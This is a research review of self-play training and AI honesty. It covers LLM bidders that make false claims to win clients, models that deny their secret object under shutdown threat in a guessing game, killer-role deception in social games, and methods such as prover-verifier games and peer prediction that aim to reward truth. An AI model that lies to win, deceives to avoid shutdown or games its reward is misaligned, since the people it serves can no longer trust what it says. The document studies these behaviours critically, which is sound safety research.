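After a session of five rounds, a bidder improves its strategy by reading the record, working out why it won or lost, and writing new instructions for itself. The next table shows the results when the prompt told bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, without mentioning deception.

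| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 0.08 → 0.44 | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.04 → 0.20 | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

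When the prompt explicitly allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes models drift towards deception, and all six models in the table made more false claims after rewriting their strategies.

However, the bidders were already making false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they had learned anything. Most of the deception therefore came from the models, the prompt and the scenarios, and there was little room for it to become more common. More lies don't explain the extra wins very well either. GPT-5 won eight times as often while making 13% more false claims. With deception allowed, Qwen's false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82, although the paper's text describes an increase. (The share of Qwen's turns that contained a false claim did rise, from 0.70 to 0.82.)

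The win rates are also puzzling. The client has to name one of the two bidders, so bidders should win half the time on average. Yet in the starting condition, no model won more than 12% of the time in either seat. Qwen's final win rate of 56% is close to the 50% expected of an evenly matched bidder. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing whatever stopped both sides from winning at the start.

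The measures of deception have a similar problem. In the starting condition each bidder makes a single statement, so the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of statements with one. But for Qwen with deception allowed, the paper reports 0.94 for sessions and 0.70 for statements.

Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a strategy that no rival can displace once most of the population uses it. But their bidders rewrote their strategies only once in each run, which is enough to show a direction of change but not that deception would persist over many generations.

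### Questioning an opponent

In a longer format without any rewriting, the bidders could question each other's claims while the client watched. Even when the prompt said nothing about deception, bidders still made a false claim in 80% to 92% of sessions. The average number of false claims was between 2.9 and 3.7, about the same as when each bidder made just one statement.

That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes an opponent is enough to keep a speaker honest, but these opponents had little evidence to use. A bidder can't see its rival's profile, so it can call a promise doubtful but can't prove it false, and the client can't check. In debate, by contrast, the honest side is supposed to be able to point to something the judge can verify.

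Ying and colleagues also report that Kimi won 80% of its contests with Qwen when the prompt didn't mention deception and 66% when it allowed deception. They conclude that restraint beats indiscriminate lying, but the comparison can't support this because both bidders got the same permission, and Qwen's share of wins rose from 20% to 34%.

### Can an honest bidder win?

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues varied the guidance they gave Gemini, Kimi and Qwen for rewriting their strategies. They gave some bidders none, told others to use deceptive tactics if these improved their chances, and told others not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. The experiment covered only ten scenarios.

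Gemini won every bid when advised to be honest, but the bidders given this advice still made false claims. They did so in about 40% of their turns, compared with 82% for Gemini and Qwen without guidance. However, Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session with the advice, 5.3 to 5.4, up from about 3.7 without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their formula defines it as a count of false claims. These bidders' basic instructions also allowed them to misrepresent themselves. The experiment therefore tested models given conflicting instructions about lying, and it provides little evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

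The evidence that lying transfers better to new situations is also thin because the bidders developed a strategy in one scenario and tried it in only nine others. With the advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won all nine. With the honesty advice, Qwen had a win rate of 0.67, equivalent to winning three fewer scenarios.

Ying and colleagues make a stronger case that the false claims were deliberate. In the runs without guidance, Gemini chose deception in its written reflections in 80% of turns, and Qwen did so in 60%. Kimi wrote in one reflection that it had given misleading information and called this bluffing, which a model that had just forgotten its own costs wouldn't write.

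### Losing a game and being shut down

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model it can lose is not enough to make it lie. In the paper's version of Twenty Questions, the model secretly chooses an object from a short list, such as spoon, fork and knife, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then copy the whole conversation several times. In each copy, they name a different object from the list and ask whether it is the secret one. A model that sticks to its choice answers yes in exactly one copy. If a model answers no in every copy, at least one answer contradicts its choice.

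One version of the prompt contained only the rules of the game. A second added that the model loses if the user gets a yes, and a third also added that a losing model would be shut down immediately. The table shows how often each model denied every object.

| Model | Rules only | Can lose | Shutdown if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
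| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

Each cell had about 300 games, so the possibility of losing produced roughly four lies from Gemini and one from Qwen. The threat of shutdown had a far larger effect on both models but none on GPT-4o.

Differences in the instructions and in how lies were counted may explain why models lied so rarely in the guessing game and so often in the Bidding Arena. Under the rules of the guessing game, the model must keep its object fixed, and denying every object makes the game invalid, so a lie breaks an explicit rule. The bidders had no such rule, and their instructions asked for a sales pitch. Marioriyad and colleagues also count only flat contradictions, whereas the Bidding Arena's auditor counts exaggerated promises. A prompt that asks a model to compete can apparently produce very little deception or a great deal, depending on what else is in the prompt.

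The guessing game is good evidence against the idea that any mention of winning makes a model lie. It doesn't show what training would do, because the models never experienced a defeat and had no chance to learn that denying the object helps them win. If the rare lies won games, reinforcement learning would make them more common.

### Skill at lying

When a game calls for deception, more capable models tend to be better at it. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a murder mystery in which one player is secretly the killer. After each murder, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to banish someone. The killer often denied the crime and accused others. More advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they argued more persuasively rather than because they took different actions.

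*Among Us*, a study of 18 models in a game of the same type, found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. Competition may not be the cause, because developers use reinforcement learning for many purposes and the models that have had more of it usually differ in other ways too. Neither study trained a model to win its game, so they can't show whether training to win teaches models to lie. They do suggest that a stronger model's extra wins at Truth and Deception could come from its games as the deceiver.

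### The missing honesty test

None of the papers on Adversarial Taboo, SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith reports testing whether self-play made the model less honest with its users, and we know of no such test elsewhere. The count of misleading messages in Deal or No Deal comes closest, but it included mistakes as well as lies and left out the zero-sum version of the game. SPIN's higher TruthfulQA scores don't answer the question, because SPIN trains the model to imitate example answers and has no game to win.

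SPIRAL would be an informative model to test. Liu and colleagues trained it without a penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing in the reward protected the honesty it had picked up from human text. They list reward hacking (scoring well without learning the intended skill) as a possible risk and report seeing no significant cases. But a lie that helped the model win the negotiation game wouldn't count as reward hacking, because it is part of playing the game well.

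There are also reasons to expect little damage. The training lasted only 400 steps at a very low learning rate, and a model can't gain by saying something false in tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, where only the moves count. If SPIRAL has made a model less honest, the negotiation game is the most likely source. Liu and colleagues already have a copy trained only on that game, which they could compare with the others.

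## Can self-play reward truth without a human judge?

Self-play can reward truth without a human judge if the rewards depend on something that changes when the truth changes. Researchers have replaced the judge with documents, with questions that have known answers, and with the reports of other people or models. For questions about code, a program's real output can also replace the judge. Rewards based on documents or answer keys favor the truth only where those sources are correct. Rewarding reports for predicting other reports needs no answer key, but it can't work as a two-player zero-sum game.

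### Questions from a hidden document

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both a challenger and a reasoner. The challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, then writes a question and the answer it finds in the passage. The reasoner sees only the question and attempts it eight times. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the challenger's answer and 0 otherwise.

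The challenger earns most when half of the attempts are correct. If p is the share of correct attempts, its reward is

exp( −( p(1 − p) − 0.25 )² / 0.02 )

The reward for a question is 1 when four of eight attempts are correct, 0.82 when two or six are, 0.37 when one or seven are, and 0.04 when none or all are. A badly formatted question earns −0.1. The game isn't zero-sum, because both players gain when the reasoner goes from no correct attempts to four.

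R-Zero's challenger also gets the most reward when half of the solver's attempts are marked correct, but R-Zero marks an attempt correct if it matches the solver's own majority answer. The solver can therefore be rewarded for repeating a wrong answer, whereas a SPICE reasoner that gives the same wrong answer eight times gets no reward.

The challenger generated harder questions as training progressed. Early on, it used a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the passage to generate a question about how far an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses was from its star. The reasoner had to use ratios to find the answer, which was the Earth–Sun distance given in the passage.

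Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with two other self-play methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero. R-Zero uses no outside information. In Absolute Zero, a model writes programming tasks, and the answers are checked by running the code. They also tried a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a fixed challenger. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger challenger | SPICE |
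|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first for all four models, but these systems differ in more than their use of documents. In a cleaner test on the smaller Qwen model, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. About five points of the improvement came without documents, and the documents added about three more.

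Another test changed only the challenger's reward. When the challenger earned one minus the reasoner's success rate, which makes the game close to zero-sum, the average fell from 44.9 to 40.7, the lowest among the four rewards tested. Liu and colleagues explain that a difficult question isn't necessarily useful to learn from. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed, because the challenger writes the answer key and a question counts as valid if its format is right. If the challenger misreads the passage, the reasoner will probably fail every time. That earns the challenger the full reward under the near-zero-sum rule, but only 0.04 under SPICE's own rule.

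### If the document is wrong

SPICE rewards answers that agree with the document, so it can reward a false answer when the document is false. Liu and colleagues write that grounding keeps the answers factually accurate, but they report no test with false documents, and none of their benchmarks measures honesty.

Suppose 80% of the passages about chewing gum repeat the misconception that it stays in your stomach for seven years. A reasoner that can't see the passage gets an average reward of 0.8 for repeating the misconception and 0.2 for giving the correct answer, so its best strategy is to repeat the misconception every time. Self-play fine-tuning on the same passages would have stopped at repeating it 80% of the time.

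The few correct passages wouldn't help much either. Once the reasoner always answers "seven years", it is marked right on every question from a false passage and wrong on every question from a correct one. Both kinds of question earn the challenger 0.04, so it earns more by generating questions about something else, and the misconception stays.

The method relies on whoever chose the documents instead of a judge. It can still make a model better informed, because well-chosen documents are probably right far more often than a small model's guesses.

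### Questions with known answers

An answer key offers more control than a pile of documents. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used one to train a model whose solutions to school mathematics problems would be easy to check. Each round had three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from the answer key to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
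2. A larger model, the prover, receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky one tries to write an incorrect solution that does.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and −V′ when it doesn't. For example, a helpful prover whose solution scores 0.8 above average gets 0.8 if the answer is right and −0.8 if it is wrong, whereas a preference model would have rewarded the convincing wrong answer.

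Kirchner and colleagues prove that at any Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. In the proof, the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and nothing guarantees that training real models will reach such an equilibrium.

The experiments are more than two years old and used models from the GPT-4 family. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. With the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and people judged both models' solutions about equally accurately. The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% against 80%.

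One variation removed the roles and rewarded the prover for a high verifier score, whether or not the answer was right. In each round, training continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then learned from those failures, again using the answer key, and later provers generally took longer to find a weakness. Some verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 training steps. A model rewarded for persuading a fixed verifier can therefore lose most of its accuracy, but a verifier that keeps learning from known answers is harder to fool.

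*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the prover's job in two. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The new method still needs the answer key, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

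Training with an answer key is most useful if the habits the model learns carry over to questions without one. Kirchner and colleagues hope they will, but they trained on a single data set and didn't test this. Another option is to write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2025 method, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed procedure sends the model queries about each answer and must reject wrong answers from any prover. This removes the trained verifier's weaknesses, but somebody has to know how to write the procedure.

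### A generator of false statements

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model against each other, one as a generator and one as a detector. The generator sees a question with reference passages and writes a plausible but incorrect answer. The detector decides whether the passages support an answer, and earns a reward of 1 for each correct decision.

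A frozen copy of the detector judges each false answer ten times to determine the generator's reward. The generator earns 0.7 if the copy catches the answer three times and 0.1 if the copy catches it nine times. It earns nothing if the copy never catches the answer, because the detector would have little chance of learning from it.

The loop's labels depend on two outside data sets, although Yang and colleagues describe it as working "without external supervision". The detector is first trained on RAGTruth, in which people marked unsupported statements in model-written text. The other data set, HotpotQA, supplies questions with known answers. The generator earns a reward only if its answer omits the correct one or names something that appears in neither the question nor the passages. The base model writes the truthful examples, and the known answers are used to filter out its mistakes.

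Without these checks, the generator stopped producing falsehoods. Yang and colleagues read ten of its answers and found no false ones, yet its average reward was a perfect 1. (The published formula gives at most 0.9, so the reward in that run must have been different.) The generator could get past the lie detector most easily by telling the truth. But the true answers would have entered the detector's training data with the label "false", so the game still didn't reward honesty. With all the checks in place, nine out of ten answers were false.

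Over three rounds, the detector's F1 score on RAGTruth rose from 70.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning to 74.3. GPT-4o scored 74.5. F1 combines how many unsupported answers the detector catches with how often the answers it flags are actually unsupported. On a second benchmark, another model's score rose from 82.5 to 84.4 in two rounds. When its generator stayed fixed, the score rose to 83.3 in the first round and fell to 73.6 in the second. As in the poker experiments, an opponent that improved along with the model worked better than a fixed one.

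The detector learns to predict whether a passage supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If the passage contains the chewing gum misconception, a correct answer that contradicts it counts as a hallucination.

### Paying for agreement, minus chance

Peer prediction rewards people or models for how well their reports predict other reports, so it doesn't need documents or known answers. The simplest version rewards two people whenever they agree, but both can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question.

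*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a remedy that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. Suppose Ann and Ben report whether restaurants were noisy or quiet. They both visit one restaurant, Ann alone visits a second, and Ben alone visits a third. Neither knows which restaurant they both visited. Each earns 1 point if their reports on the shared restaurant agree, and loses 1 point if Ann's report on the second agrees with Ben's report on the third.

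If Ann and Ben both call the shared restaurant noisy, but Ann calls her other restaurant quiet and Ben calls his noisy, each earns 1. If all four reports are "noisy", the reward and the penalty cancel.

We can calculate the averages using an example distribution from Shnayder and colleagues. Both people find a restaurant noisy 40% of the time, both find it quiet 30% of the time, and they disagree the other 30%. Each person finds 55% of restaurants noisy. We calculated the payments ourselves.

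| Behaviour | Agree on the shared restaurant | Agree on different restaurants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Both swap "noisy" and "quiet" | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| One swaps, the other is honest | 30% | 49.5% | −0.195 |
| Both always report "noisy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One always reports "noisy", the other is honest | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, since Ann can't gain by changing her reports while Ben is honest. It also pays more than if both report "noisy" every time, although that is an equilibrium too. But if both swap the labels, they are paid exactly as much as for honesty. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls a payment rule strongly truthful if honesty pays more than every other pair of strategies except such swaps.

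This result requires that Ann and Ben care only about the payments and that their impressions tend to agree. The restaurants must be independent draws from the same distribution, so that Ann and Ben learn nothing about one restaurant from another. With more than two possible answers, the designer must also know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from many reports.

Ann and Ben must also have nothing else to coordinate on. Suppose they both report "noisy" whenever the restaurant's name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half of the names do. Their reports would always match on the shared restaurant and would match half the time on different restaurants, so each would earn 0.5, more than twice what they would earn by reporting honestly. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to a 2016 paper by Gao and colleagues, who suggested checking a random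 sample of reports against the truth instead.

Such checks could also break the tie between honesty and swapping, but a small bonus for correct reports wouldn't remove the swapped equilibrium. If Ann becomes honest while Ben keeps swapping, her average falls from 0.195 to −0.195. The checks would have to be worth more than 0.39 per payment to make her change worthwhile.

### Why a zero-sum version fails

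Suppose instead that Ben pays Ann whatever she earns. When both are honest, Ben loses 0.195 on average. He can avoid the loss by always reporting "noisy", or win 0.195 by swapping the labels. Ann would then swap too, and Ben would switch back to honest reports. This is a form of matching pennies, because Ann gains when the reports on the shared restaurant match and Ben gains when they don't.

A different zero-sum rule can't fix this. When the referee scores only words, Ann can secure the value of the game while ignoring what she heard in the restaurants, and no equilibrium gives her more. Honest reports therefore can't earn her more than reports she makes up at home. Honesty can earn her more only if she and Ben gain together at the expense of whoever pays them.

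A training program can create rewards from nothing. But two copies of a model would then both gain from finding whatever is rewarded most, which might be something like the alphabet rule.

### Peer prediction for language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models judge whether a fourth model's answers were correct. (This is a different Chen from the first author of the SPIN paper.) The payment comes from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). It divides the answers into two halves, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each half, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts:

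payment = (a₁d₁ − b₁c₁) × (a₂d₂ − b₂c₂)

Here a is the number of answers that both judges call correct, d is the number that both call incorrect, and b and c are the numbers for the two kinds of disagreement.

Suppose each half contains four answers, two correct and two incorrect, and both judges can tell which are which. If both report honestly, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the payment is 16. If both call everything correct, the payment is zero. If one judge swaps "correct" and "incorrect" in all its reports, each determinant is −4, and the payment is again 16. Unlike the restaurant scheme, this one doesn't penalize a judge who swaps alone.

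Chen and colleagues prove that no strategy gives a judge a higher reward than honesty, whatever the others do, and that only a swap can match honesty's reward when the others are honest. They also prove that training converges to a unique, truthful equilibrium. Because a swap can earn the same reward, this equilibrium can be unique only among strategies close to honesty. The method keeps each model close to a truthful starting point, so part of the resulting honesty comes from the starting model.

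The proof also requires the judges' mistakes to be independent of one another given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds naturally because the models run separately. That seems too optimistic, since two of the three judges are versions of Qwen, and models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistakes.

The method raised the accuracy of the judges' majority vote on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 50.8% to 70.7%. The best alternative that Chen and colleagues tried reached 60.0%. Before the game, the three judges scored 42%, 46% and 63% individually, and afterwards all three scored between 68% and 69%. On GPQA, a harder science test with four options per question, the vote rose from about 9% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

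Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to train a model's weights. They first made an 8-billion-parameter model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it to prefer answers that received high peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers. The same training hardly changed an ordinary model, so the evidence that it restores lost accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it makes ordinary models more truthful.

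The scores tracked accuracy in some subjects but not others. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions might explain the negative correlation, since two models that both believe the seven-year story can predict each other's answers well.

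Deceptive answers can also score higher than honest ones when too many participants deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened once two of the four participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. In self-play, every participant may be a copy of the same model, so an honest majority can disappear all at once.

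*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses several different models instead of copies of one model. They answer in turn, and the last answer combines the earlier ones. Each earlier answer gets a score for how well it predicts the combined answer, and the scores determine the weight of each training update. Different models probably share fewer mistakes than copies do, but any mistake they share can still end up in the combined answer.

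### Comparing the methods

The next table compares what the methods need in order to reward truth.

| Method | Main assumption | Questions covered | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | The documents are right, and the challenger reads them correctly | Those with a short answer in a document | No |
| Prover-verifier games | The answer key is right, and good habits carry over to other questions | Those with known answers, such as school mathematics | No, the helpful prover and the verifier gain together |
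| Hallucination Self-Play | The human labels and known answers are right | Whether a passage supports a statement | Nearly, for the false answers |
| Peer prediction | Reporters make independent mistakes and have nothing else to coordinate on | Any that several reporters can judge separately | No, and a two-player version can't be |

Hallucination Self-Play comes closest to a zero-sum game. When the detector catches a false answer in three of ten attempts, it earns 0.3 on average and the generator earns 0.7. This works because the label comes from outside the game, so neither player can change it by choosing different words. Peer prediction has only the players' reports to score, and a designer has to give up the zero-sum contest to reward honest reporting.

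Peer prediction covers the most questions, including matters of opinion that have no answer key, but it rewards models for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. If every model in the game believed the misconception about chewing gum, peer prediction would reward them for repeating it, while an answer key written by a doctor would still reward the correct answer.
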